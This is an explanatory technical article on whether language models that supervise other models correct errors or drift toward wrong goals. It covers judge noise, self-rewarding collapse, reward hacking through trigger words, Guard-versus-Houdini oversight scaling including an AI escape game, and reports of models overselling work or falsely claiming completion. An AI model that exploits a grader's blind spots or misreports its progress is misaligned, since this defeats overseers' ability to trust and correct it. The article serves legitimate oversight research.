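# Whether language models that supervise other language models correct errors or drift toward a wrong goal

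## What recursive supervision is, and four ways "correct" can be unclear

In recursive supervision, language models judge or train another language model, and models also produce, check or train those judgements. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Developers turn it into a useful assistant by training it on feedback about its answers. At first people gave that feedback, but people are slow and expensive, and some of the work developers now want from models is too long or technical for most people to assess. Models have therefore taken over part of the grading, and researchers have proposed giving them more.

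Researchers disagree about whether an added check would catch mistakes that earlier checks missed or approve the same mistakes again. The disagreement is hardest to settle for work such as policy advice or research judgement, where nobody can state exactly what a correct answer is.

### Training from feedback

The basic loop has two parts, a policy and a judge. The policy is the model being trained. It assigns a probability to every possible reply to a request and answers by drawing one from that distribution. The judge scores the reply, or compares two replies and picks the better one. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring replies more probable, and the loop repeats. If r(x, y) is the judge's score for reply y to request x, training aims to maximize the average r(x, y) over the replies the policy itself produces. Whether a reply is true therefore affects training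 only to the extent that it affects the score. For example, if a policy answers a medical question cautiously 30% of the time and boldly 70% of the time, and the judge keeps scoring the cautious reply higher, the proportions may reverse after some rounds.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes a version in which a user gives feedback on a sample of the policy's behaviour and a separate reward model learns to predict that feedback. The reward model then scores everything else the policy does. The user doesn't have to rate every output or know how to do the task, but does have to recognise a good result. A later method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), drops the separate reward model. It trains the policy directly on pairs of replies, making the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one.

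In both versions, a language model with written scoring instructions can do the judging. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists flexible criteria and readable explanations among the strengths of such judges. It also lists weaknesses, including that they favor models similar to themselves and sometimes use criteria that nobody supplied. Whoever does the judging, the score is a proxy, a measurable signal that stands in for the intended target. The intended target is what the people who set up the supervision want the model to do or get right.

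### How the supervision becomes recursive

The loop becomes recursive when models also supply, check or train the judge. Each step of checking is a layer. The five families of design below recur in the literature, as does debate, in which models argue opposing sides before a judge.

Critique of critique is the simplest form of recursive supervision. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) define it in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. A critic reads a question and two candidate answers, reasons about them and gives its own answer. A second-order critic reads all of that plus a rival critique, then gives its own answer. Because every level ends in an answer to the original question, an experimenter with a trusted answer key can compare accuracy across levels.

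In recursive reward modelling, Leike and colleagues start with an agent A₁ that learns from ordinary user feedback. A₁ then helps the user evaluate the work of a more capable agent A₂, A₂ helps with A₃, and so on, with the user doing a smaller share of the evaluation each round. For an agent that writes fantasy novels, the helpers might summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how each character develops.

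Iterated amplification works by splitting questions up. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) have a person break a question into subquestions, pass these to copies of the current model and combine the replies. The model then learns to reproduce what the whole team produced, which makes the next team stronger. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the variant based on imitation as training a model M to imitate Amp(M), where Amp(M) is a human who answers with access to M. The standard for a good answer is implicit in how the person combines the parts, with no outside score. Christiano and colleagues note that combining them usually takes value judgements as well as facts. Their experiments used five algorithmic puzzles, with a hand-coded program in the person's place, so they did not test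 whether people can split up messier questions.

In constitutional training, a method from the AI company Anthropic, people write a list of principles. The model works out what the principles require in each case and evaluates its own answers against them. Those evaluations become the training signal.

Self-rewarding training relies least on people. In the summary given by *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), a single model generates several replies, scores them and selects pairs of better and worse replies to train on. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a third role, the meta-judge, in which the same model compares two of its own judgements of one reply. The model then trains as a judge on the preferred judgement.

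The families differ most in where they keep an external anchor, a source of correction that the supervised models neither produce nor influence. Recursive reward modelling and amplification, as first proposed, keep a person in every round. In self-rewarding training, human input can be limited to the starting model and some initial grading examples.

### One memo, two layers of checking

Suppose a city council asks for a memo on whether to charge drivers who enter the city centre. One model writes the memo, a second critiques it and scores it four out of five, and a third grades the critique. Training then uses the score to adjust the writer and the third model's grade to adjust the critic.

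The council wants advice that leads to a good decision. The memo's score of four points reflects only how the text looks to a reader with the critic's knowledge. The critic can check whether the memo cites figures, answers the obvious objections and agrees with the critic's training data on road charges, but it cannot observe the city's traffic five years from now.

The third model's instructions determine what its grade measures. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* uses a prompt for choosing which of two judgements is more accurate according to the original scoring rubric. That rubric awards points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clear organisation and evident expertise, so the grade measures how closely a judgement follows the rubric. If the council's rubric doesn't cover whether the traffic forecast is sound, a critique that ignores the forecast can still follow the rubric perfectly,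 and the third model can give it a high grade.

The third model could instead be told to check whether the flaws the critique describes are really in the memo. If the critique says a table counts the toll revenue twice, the third model can look at the table, which is easier than auditing the whole memo. But this grade measures only whether the complaints are accurate, so it gives the critic no reason to look for more flaws or to mention every flaw it notices.

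How closely either grade follows the council's interest depends on what sort of question the memo has to answer.

### Four kinds of unclear correctness

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, distinguished between crisp and fuzzy tasks in a November 2024 post. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) treat the distinction as a spectrum. Crisp tasks, such as mathematical proofs, have clear criteria, and experts reliably agree about what is correct. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues add a category of hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is also systematically flawed, and argue that alignment research is full of them.

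The word "fuzzy" covers more than one difficulty. *Benchmarking Real Work* separates tasks whose goal is unclear from tasks whose goal is clear but whose success is hard to check. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* argues against treating "hard to verify" tasks as a single natural category. Four cases matter for recursive supervision, and the council's memo contains all four.

Sometimes there is an answer key, meaning a trusted record of correct answers, but the supervisor doesn't have it. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of competition math problems, whose final answers are trivial to check with the key and laborious to check without it. Experimenters make use of this difference by hiding the key. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) proposes tasks on which specialists succeed and unaided non-specialists fail,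 so that the specialists can judge afterwards how well a supervision method worked. In other tasks, getting the key takes money or time. Christiano and colleagues point out that several years of economic growth may show whether a policy was good, but such slow feedback is of little use for training. The memo's claim about present traffic can be checked against the city's records, and its forecast can be checked after the charge has run for a while, so both have a definite correct answer even though the supervisor doesn't have it.

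Quality can also be easy to recognise but hard to define. Few people could write a rule that separates pictures with a bus from pictures without one, yet people agree on which pictures show a bus. Bowkis and colleagues use this as their example of a fuzzy task that is easy to supervise, and they put much ordinary writing in the same group. The memo's clarity belongs there too. A judge can learn such standards from enough examples, and an experimenter can test the judge against a panel of readers.

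A panel doesn't help when its members share a mistake. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, without evidence for it. Opinion shifted only with the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues cite the episode to show how consistently expert judgement can fail. If every reviewer of the memo holds the same wrong belief about how road charges affect shops, their agreement will look like confirmation, and a judge that learns from their approval will learn the false belief too.

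Finally, some questions may have no single right answer, such as how much commuters should be inconvenienced to give residents cleaner air. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is concerned with tasks that include judging which of two replies is less offensive, and allows that such judgements may have no one correct answer. According to *AI working within norms, AI working on norms*, the usual response in subjective domains is to model the average or the spread of human responses and to represent a range of perspectives. Someone must still choose whose responses count, a choice that Leike and colleagues explicitly left outside their 2018 proposal. Until someone makes that choice, an error rate has no meaning here. A stack of judges that always favoured commuters would be settling a political question, even if the process were described as quality control.

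### Goodhart's law and drift

Christiano and colleagues quote the common statement of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A measure is usually a fair guide to a goal under the conditions in which people chose it. Strong pressure to raise the measure changes those conditions, because the easiest way to raise it may do nothing for the goal. Their example is user satisfaction, which is easy to record and plausibly related to long-term benefit. An agent trained hard on satisfaction ratings might learn to maintain false appearances or manipulate users into rating it highly.

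The effect is visible in games because they have their own score. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues (2018), who trained a reward model to score play in Atari games, froze it, and then trained a new agent against it from scratch. The reward model's estimate of performance rose while the true game score plummeted. Leike and colleagues attribute such failures partly to the freezing, because without new user feedback nobody can close the loopholes that the agent finds.

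Drift here means a growing gap between a proxy that improves or holds steady and an intended target that does not improve. Let P(t) be the average proxy score after round t on a fixed set of tasks, and T(t) the average score on the best trusted measure of the intended target, both on the same scale. Drift has occurred between round s and a later round t if P(t) ≥ P(s), T(t) ≤ T(s), and P(t) − T(t) is larger than P(s) − T(s). The rounds may be rounds of training or added layers of checking. Suppose the judge's approval of a model's memos rises from 60% to 85% while the share that independent experts find sound falls from 55% to 50%. This is drift, because the gap has grown from 5 points to 35 and the experts' figure has not improved. If the experts' figure had risen to 65%, the judge's approval rate would overstate a real improvement, which is a less serious fault.

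The definition requires some access to T. If an answer key exists, the experimenter can reveal it at the end. If people can recognise quality, a fresh panel can judge the results. If human judgement is itself flawed, determining T takes an experiment or the passage of time. If no single answer exists, T can only mean agreement with some stated group or procedure.

Averaging several judges' scores reduces random error but not a bias the judges share. If each score equals the true quality plus a shared bias b and independent noise with standard deviation σ, averaging n judges shrinks the noise to σ/√n and leaves b unchanged. A fixed b would not by itself make the gap between score and true quality grow. Drift becomes likely when the size of the mistake depends on something the policy can change, such as length or a confident tone. A judge's mistake is an exploitable error if training can teach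 the policy to trigger it for a higher score. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* lists noisy oversight and systematic oversight errors as separate problems for this reason, and compares the systematic kind to a clever student with a less intelligent teacher. The student can learn which wrong answers earn high marks.

The student in this comparison knows that the answers are wrong, but drift does not require knowledge or intent. Bowkis and colleagues reserve the word "scheming" for a model that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. They argue that serious undetected errors can arise without it, because training on human approval leaves in place the errors that people do not notice. Some behaviour falls between scheming and unnoticed error. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 account based on its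 writer's own experience, describes models that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not. Such behaviour could result from rewards for looking finished, without any long-term plan. A scheming model could produce the same divergence between P and T, so the two curves alone cannot identify the cause.

### Two rival expectations

The optimistic view is that checking work is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues assume this for many tasks, though not all, and support it with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take exponentially long with known methods, whereas checking a proposed trip is quick. They concede that checking the answer to a yes-or-no question may be as hard as finding it, and suggest asking for an explanation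 as well. Wen and colleagues argue that a critique of a long proof has already picked out the steps that matter, so judging the critique should be easier than judging the proof, and each further level of critique should be easier still to judge. On this view, a weak supervisor can oversee strong work if there are enough levels of critique.

The opposing expectation is that each layer inherits the faults of the last. One objection is to the analogy itself. The round trip can be checked quickly because everyone agrees beforehand on what counts as one. *My AI model delta compared to Christiano* describes someone who wants to know which refrigerator best serves their own long-term values but does not understand those values well. Even a purported proof would not help, because this person could not tell whether it makes the right assumptions about their values.

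Models with shared origins may also share biases. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the judge tended to favour long replies, and the meta-judge, being the same model, tended to favour long judgements, so the researchers had to filter for length at both levels. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to extend beyond copies of one model, since different models may have similar training data or have learned from the same reward model. When models make errors on the same items for these reasons, their agreement is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems.

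In 2018, Leike and colleagues left open which of these expectations is right. They asked whether mistakes by agent Aₖ₋₁ lead to larger mistakes in training Aₖ, or whether designers can set up the process so that small mistakes die out, for example by using several agents together or training agents to look for errors. If the accumulated error is bounded and reward modelling works at each step, they wrote, one can argue for the whole hierarchy much as mathematicians use induction to prove a statement about all the natural numbers.

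## Theory: when another layer removes errors and when a training loop fixes them in place

Mathematics can show whether small mistakes disappear or grow, but only for setups much simpler than the layers of models used in practice. The simplest setup has one policy and one judge, which scores every reply 1 or 0.

### One judge that makes mistakes

A judge of this kind can accept a wrong reply, which is a false positive, or reject a correct one, which is a false negative. Let FP be the share of wrong replies that it accepts and FN the share of correct replies that it rejects. A correct reply then scores 1 − FN on average, and a wrong reply scores FP. The difference is

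J = (1 − FN) − FP = 1 − FP − FN

Statisticians call J Youden's index. A perfect judge has J = 1. A judge that tosses a coin for every reply has FP = FN = 0.5, so J = 0. If J is negative, wrong replies score better on average than correct ones.

Only this difference matters, because of how common training algorithms use scores. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard method for training reasoning models, draws several replies to the same request, subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score and divides by the spread. Replies that scored above average become more probable. Adding the same amount to every score would change nothing. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, shows that subtracting the average therefore removes the constant FP and leaves a signal J times as strong as a perfect judge's.

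Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into an equation for p, the probability that the policy answers a given request wrongly:

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the spread of the scores. Everything on the right side apart from J and the minus sign is positive, so the sign of J determines whether wrong answers become more or less common. They disappear if J is positive and replace correct ones if J is negative. If J is zero, the policy changes only at random.

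According to Rad and colleagues, when J is positive, noise slows learning but doesn't change where it ends up. They estimate that training needs roughly twice as many steps at J = 0.5. Their formulas show that the slowdown can be greater late in training. If the judge never rejects a correct reply, the remaining error shrinks as 1/t², where t is training time, so cutting it to a tenth takes about 3.2 times as long. If the judge rejects even a few correct replies, the error shrinks as 1/t and the same cut takes ten times as long.

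To test the equation, Gupta and Joshi corrupted the test results while training a small Qwen model to write Python programs. Accuracy on separate validation problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. However, the runs had a fixed length, and noise lowered the accuracy reached by the end. At J = 0.3, they report accuracy of 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% with clean rewards.

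Even a perfectly accurate judge cannot correct a policy at p = 1, because the policy never produces a correct reply for the judge to reward. Rad and colleagues find that when several replies are correct, GRPO tends to concentrate on whichever was most probable at the start. For example, a city council that could have had several kinds of sound memo on road charges would end up with one.

### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

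The equation holds for errors that occur at random among equally correct replies. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) contrast these with systematic errors, which depend on something in the request or the reply, such as a keyword. If the policy can learn to trigger systematic errors, a J that starts close to 1 gives no protection.

Suppose a policy answers a hard question correctly 1% of the time, and the judge's only fault is that it accepts any reply containing a certain stock phrase. Another 2% of replies are wrong and contain the phrase, and the remaining 97% are wrong and lack it. The judge accepts 2 of every 99 wrong replies, so its false-positive rate is about 2% and J is about 0.98. If training multiplies the probability of every accepted reply by the same factor until the rejected ones vanish, the policy will give two wrong replies for every correct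 one. The judge accepts all of these, so its false-positive rate is now 100% and J is 0. The outcome could be worse under GRPO, because wrong replies with the phrase were more common than correct ones at the start, and the most probable of several equally rewarded behaviors tends to displace the others.

Egashira and colleagues produced such failures on purpose. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly, and altered the checker so that it also accepted any reply containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", models mostly kept reasoning properly and began their replies with the word. When it was "python", they wrote computer code and made up its output. Gupta and Joshi report accuracies of 85.6% with the unaltered checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

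The altered checker never rejected a correct answer, so FN was zero and J could never go below zero. The equation for random errors would therefore rule out a collapse. The collapse happened anyway because the policy was in effect choosing between habits, and one habit that ruined the arithmetic earned the reward every time.

Counting errors in advance also does little to predict the outcome. In another of these experiments, a lopsided pattern of errors around the true answer led to collapse, while a symmetric version with strictly more errors led only to a plateau.

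Some systematic errors stay harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) covers training on ordinary software tests that let some faulty programs through but still separate good programs from bad on average. J is then well above zero, so in theory false positives should not multiply, and they did not in any of the three model families tested. In two of the families, the share of false positives stayed level instead of shrinking. Gupta and Joshi know of no analysis of exploitable errors comparable to the one for random errors, and they call this the largest gap in the theory.

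In recursive supervision, the judge also changes during training. Rad and colleagues point out that their equation then gives only the direction of learning at each moment. The judge would have to keep J above zero on whatever the policy has recently learned to write.

### Several judges

If one judge is unreliable, an obvious remedy is to average several. Let each judge's error have variance s², and let the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The variance of the average of n judges is then

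(s²/n) · (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A panel of m fully independent judges would have variance s²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With nine judges and ρ = 0.44, the denominator is 1 + 8 × 0.44 = 4.52, so the nine votes count as about two independent votes. Adding similar judges hardly helps, because the effective number of votes never exceeds 1/ρ, here about 2.3. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar average correlation of 0.39. Such a panel may still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, applies the same formula to 21 judge configurations and finds them worth about 2.6 votes, yet the panel outperformed each of its members.

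The formula gives the variance of an average, so it does not directly give the chance that a majority is wrong, which depends on how the mistakes overlap. Suppose each of nine judges is right 80% of the time. If they err independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Now suppose that on 44% of questions all nine give the same verdict, which is right 80% of the time, and on the rest they vote independently. The correlation between their errors is then 0.44, and the majority is right only about 90% of the time. Even an infinite panel would be wrong on almost 9% of questions.

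A statistical test that ignores this overlap will understate the uncertainty in its results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that, for one panel of ten judges, such a test understates the variance by a factor of about 2.85.

When a policy is trained against a panel of nine judges, majority voting protects against quirks peculiar to one model, because fooling a single judge doesn't change the verdict. But if a trigger fools five of them, it changes the verdict every time, and the policy can exploit it just as it would exploit a single judge. Gupta and Joshi found no tests of methods for combining correlated judges during training.

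### Layers in a chain

The reliability of several layers of checking depends on whether all of them must work or any one is enough. If all must work and they fail independently, their reliabilities multiply. Five layers that are each 95% reliable all work with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. Each layer would have to be about 99% reliable for all five to work 95% of the time.

Adding a layer of supervision can remove errors if any single layer can veto a reply, because independent judges' chances of accepting a wrong reply multiply. A judge that accepts 30% of wrong replies and rejects 10% of correct ones has J = 0.60, where J is the share of correct replies accepted minus the share of wrong replies accepted. If a second, independent judge of the same quality must also approve, the pair accepts only 9% of wrong replies but rejects 19% of correct ones, and J rises to 0.72. With three judges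 J is 0.70, and with five it is 0.59, slightly worse than with one. Each extra judge reduces false positives but adds false negatives, so the best number here is two. If all the judges made the same mistakes, the extra layers would remove no errors.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, analyse a different chain, made up of successive generations of supervisors. A trusted weak model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next. They treat each step as a contest between a Guard, which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Both have Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, and the Guard wins with probability

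1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where E_G and E_H are the ratings of Guard and Houdini at that particular game. A model's rating at the game depends in turn on its general ability. The rating is flat while the model is too weak to play, rises in a straight line once it can, and goes flat again when more ability no longer helps. Engels and colleagues divide the total ability gap into n equal steps, multiply the Guard's chances at each step and look for the n that gives the largest product.

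Smaller steps make each contest easier for the Guard, but they add contests that it could lose. For example, suppose the strongest model is 800 points above the first Guard in general ability, game skill rises one for one with ability, and a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal ability. Overseeing the strongest model in one step succeeds about 9% of the time, compared with 25% for two steps, 33% for four and 27% for eight. Without the Guard's advantage, intermediate steps only reduce the chance of success, from about 1.0% with one step to about 0.8% with two.

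The general result is similar. More steps help when the game favours the Guard at equal ability, and a single step is best when it favours the Houdini. Engels and colleagues estimated the slopes by having language models play four games. At a gap of 400 points, with the best number of steps, they predict success rates of 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a party game about finding a hidden killer), 10.0% for spotting sabotaged code and 9.4% for a simulated AI escape. The debate figure looks better than it is because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

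These percentages assume that the contests are independent, that a model that passes its own inspection becomes entirely trustworthy as an inspector, and that no later step can repair an earlier failure. The overseen models also play to win because they are instructed to, and the measure of their general ability comes from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between real steps could make errors compound or fade.

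The product also applies to Leike and colleagues' induction argument for recursive reward modelling. If every step has the same small chance of failure, the chance that all steps succeed shrinks towards zero as the hierarchy grows. For the argument to hold at unlimited height, the failure rates must fall fast enough from step to step that their sum stays finite, or some later check must be able to undo earlier mistakes. The nested model leaves out this second possibility.

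### When the policy supplies its own score

The judges discussed so far are separate from the policy. A self-generated reward instead comes from the policy's own outputs or confidence, with no outside check. In the most common version, majority voting, the policy answers the same question many times, the most frequent answer is treated as correct, and every reply that matches it gets a reward of 1.

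Training usually balances reward against a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a single question the policy π should maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

where r(y) is the reward for answer y, π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the maximum, take the derivative with respect to each π(y) and add a constant λ that keeps the probabilities summing to one:

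r(y) − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − β − λ = 0

Solving for π(y) and collecting the constants into Z gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

An answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). Answers with equal rewards keep the same relative probabilities, while an answer with reward 1 becomes more likely relative to an answer with reward 0 by a factor of e^(1/β).

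Suppose a policy gives a certain wrong answer with probability 0.40, the right answer with probability 0.35 and various others with a combined probability of 0.25. The wrong answer wins the vote. With β = 1 its weight becomes 0.40 × 2.718 = 1.087 while the rest keep theirs, and dividing by the new total of 1.687 gives 0.64. If the updated policy then serves as the reference for the next round, the same thing happens again:

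| Round | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The average reward equals the probability of the majority answer, so it rises from 0.40 to 0.83 in two rounds while the probability of the right answer falls from 0.35 to 0.10. This is drift as defined earlier. If the right answer had been the one that started at 0.40, the same two rounds would have raised its probability to 0.83.

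Keeping the original model as the reference throughout stops the climb at 0.64, because the vote, the reward and the reference are all the same in the second round as in the first, so the best policy is also the same. Some methods do this. For example, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, penalize distance from the initial policy. But the restraint weakens as β gets smaller. At β = 0.1, the best policy already puts more than 99.9% of its probability on the wrong answer after one round, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) lists a β of 0.001 for a run on mathematics problems. At that setting, a fixed reference does little unless training stops well short of the optimum.

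### The sharpening theorem

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses "sharpening" to mean the concentration of a model's probability on answers it already favoured. It proves that, when each training round starts from the current policy, the probability of the majority answer approaches 1 if that answer stays the same and its probability rises in every round. The remaining gap shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) per round. In the limit, the policy gives only the answer that won the first vote, although it keeps its original mix of ways to reach that answer.

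The stated speed, like the table, assumes that the policy reaches the optimum in every round. Actual training takes one gradient step per round, which He and colleagues say moves the policy only part of the way there. A probability that rises in every round can still level off below 1, so whether it approaches 1 depends on the steps not becoming too small.

The condition of a stable majority holds, in the paper's words, "for sufficiently large N", where N is the number of sampled answers. When the top two answers are almost equally likely, N has to be very large. If the wrong answer has probability 0.40 and the right one 0.35, the right answer would still win roughly three in ten first votes with 64 samples, and the loop could then train the policy towards it. In such cases, chance decides which answer wins the first vote, and later rounds make that result permanent.

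He et al. extend the analysis to rewards based on the policy's confidence, such as low entropy, and also conclude that these rewards amplify what the model already prefers. This helps only if those preferences are correct. In their training runs, accuracy rose at first and later collapsed.

The factor J may explain any early gains. When the majority answer is right, the vote accepts exactly the correct replies and J = 1. When it is wrong, the vote rejects every correct reply, so FN = 1 and J = −FP. If the wrong replies are scattered over many different answers, few match the majority, so FP is small and the policy unlearns slowly. Learning on questions where the majority is right can then outpace the damage on the others. Gupta and Joshi report a case in which, at the start of training, only 37% of the majority answers were right but 92% of the individual rewards were. As sharpening concentrates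 the wrong replies on one answer, FP grows and the damage speeds up.

### Guarantees for self-rewarding training

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* that self-rewarding training becomes more reliable with more samples and that the effect of a poor starting model fades exponentially over the rounds. They describe this as a theoretical safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. Their conclusion seems to contradict the sharpening theorem's warning.

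In this version, the reward for a reply is the logarithm of the probability that the current policy gives it. Each round draws n pairs of replies, trains the policy to reproduce the difference in reward within each pair, and uses the trained policy as the next reference. κ₀ measures the quality of the starting model. It is the average of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely reply, so a model that spreads its probability over many replies has a large κ₀.

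For a single round they show that, in the hardest cases, no algorithm can push the failure rate below roughly √(κ₀ log|Π| / n), where |Π| is the number of models that training could choose between. After T rounds, the chance that the model puts less than 1 − δ on its top reply is at most of the order of

(1 / (γδ√n)) · [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

The second term in the bracket represents the effect of the starting model, and it shrinks as T grows. The bound requires the best policy for each round to be among the models that training can reach, and β to be no larger than about 1/√n, which allows large moves away from the reference. The constants c and γ must also stay above zero, where c is the lowest probability that the model gives its top reply on any request in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top reply and the runner-up.

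The theorem measures how strongly the final model favours its own top reply, whether or not that reply is right. In the example above, with β = 1 and the other answers treated as one, a log-probability reward squares every probability and rescales. The wrong answer's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.46, 0.58, 0.73, 0.89 and 0.99 in five rounds, and it rises faster with a smaller β. The two theorems describe much the same change, but He and colleagues would call it the amplification of an error, while it counts as a success by the measure in Fu and colleagues' theorem. The guarantee therefore cannot support the claim about biases if "bias" means a tendency to be wrong.

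Even for the narrower claim, the bound guarantees less than its exponential term suggests. The minimum that defines c includes the starting model, so κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c. The term that shrinks with repeated rounds therefore starts no larger than the term that remains, and those rounds can at most halve the bracket. Long replies also make c tiny. If the most likely next token (a word or part of one) never has a probability above 0.9, a reply of 100 tokens has a probability below 0.00003. A useful guarantee then requires at least tens of thousands of samples.

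The theorem still describes a practical gain. Fu and colleagues show that when a model gives its top reply a probability of one half or less, choosing the most likely token at each step can miss that reply. Sharpening fixes this, so a model that only narrowly ranks the right answer highest can learn to produce it reliably.

### How collapse spreads between questions

Neither theorem explains one observed form of collapse, in which a policy gives the same answer to every question. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model replying "0" to every mathematics problem would always match the majority vote. If training only sharpened the policy towards its first majority answer on each question, different questions would keep different answers.

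Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, traces this collapse to the parameters that questions share. His model has N questions with two possible answers, + and −. The policy's leaning on question i is a log-odds zᵢ = uᵢ + λv, where uᵢ belongs to that question alone, v is common to all of them and λ is the strength of the sharing. In a language model v might be a preferred format or a favourite number. When three samples vote, the average push on a question standing alone is

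F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

with p the probability of answering +. The push is positive above one half and negative below it, which is ordinary sharpening. With sharing, each question moves according to

dzᵢ/dt = (η/N) F(zᵢ) + ηλ² · (average of F over all questions)

The first term has a factor of 1/N because training updates a question's private parameter only when that question comes up. Every question updates the shared parameter, so the second term does not shrink as N grows.

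If half the questions lean towards + and half towards −, the average push is zero and the shared term vanishes, but sampling noise soon upsets this balance slightly. Ding shows that a small common shift then grows as long as the average slope of F is positive. Undecided questions therefore amplify a common bias, while decided ones damp it. When all the questions are equally confident, the shift grows as long as the favoured answers have probabilities below about 0.79.

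Each question is therefore in a race to make up its mind before the common shift overwhelms it. Adding questions slows the private sharpening and leaves the shared shift more time. The critical number of questions is roughly

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln[F*/F(a)])

where δ is the size of the initial disturbance, a is the starting confidence and F* is the largest value F can take. Simulations with λ = 0.1 and favoured answers starting at about 62% put the threshold near 536 questions. Doubling λ cuts the number to about a quarter.

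In these simulations the initial majority was right on 80% of the questions, so applying the sharpening theorem to each question separately would give a predicted final accuracy of 80%. Below the threshold, final accuracy was about 80%. Above it, every question ended with the same answer and accuracy fell to chance, while the self-awarded score went to 1. The shared parameter had overturned correct majorities, which violates the theorem's condition that the majority is stable.

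Sharing can also protect against collapse. If gaining confidence on one question makes the policy more confident in its existing answers to the others, the threshold rises, and with enough of this sharing no number of questions causes collapse. Ding's account thus fits He and colleagues' finding that training was stable on small sets but collapsed on larger ones, and it allows for exceptions.

Ding then tested the idea on a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models. The network had to determine whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. One version, by design, cancelled any shift common to all inputs, and it never collapsed. When Ding restored a common shift of adjustable strength, collapse returned and became more frequent as the strength increased.

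Forecasts were less successful. Predictions based on measurements of the network before reward training were right about collapse in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse, though they did rank the riskier runs above the safer ones. In one setting the predicted risk was almost zero, but 17 of 42 runs collapsed. The theory assumes that the network's internal couplings stay fixed, but in some cases they changed during training.

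To stop the policy from giving the same answer to everything, Ding rewarded it for balancing its answers between + and − across the batch. The repetition stopped, but the policy settled on another pattern unrelated to the task, and accuracy still fell to chance. Balance is itself a proxy, and the policy achieved it without getting the sums right.

### Why the results differ

In the 0.40 to 0.35 example, the assumption that matters most is that the majority vote supplies the reward. Suppose an outside judge supplies it instead, accepting 20% of wrong answers and rejecting 10% of correct ones, at random, so that J = 0.7. The KL-regularised optimum depends on average scores, which are 0.9 for the right answer and 0.2 for any wrong one, so each round multiplies the odds of being right by e^(J/β). If β = 1 and the reference is updated after each round, the probability of the right answer rises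 from 0.35 to 0.52 and then to 0.69, even though it started out less likely than the leading wrong answer. Under the majority vote, it fell to 0.10 after two rounds.

Both cases use the same optimization, but they differ in whether the score depends on the truth or on the policy's starting preferences. Rad et al. assume a score that depends on the truth, with errors the policy cannot influence, and so find that mistakes die out whenever J is positive. He et al. and Fu et al. study scores that depend on the policy's starting preferences, and their results differ depending on whether success means a correct answer or a confident one. Ding keeps the self-generated score but drops the assumption that questions are independent, and finds that even a correct majority can then be lost.

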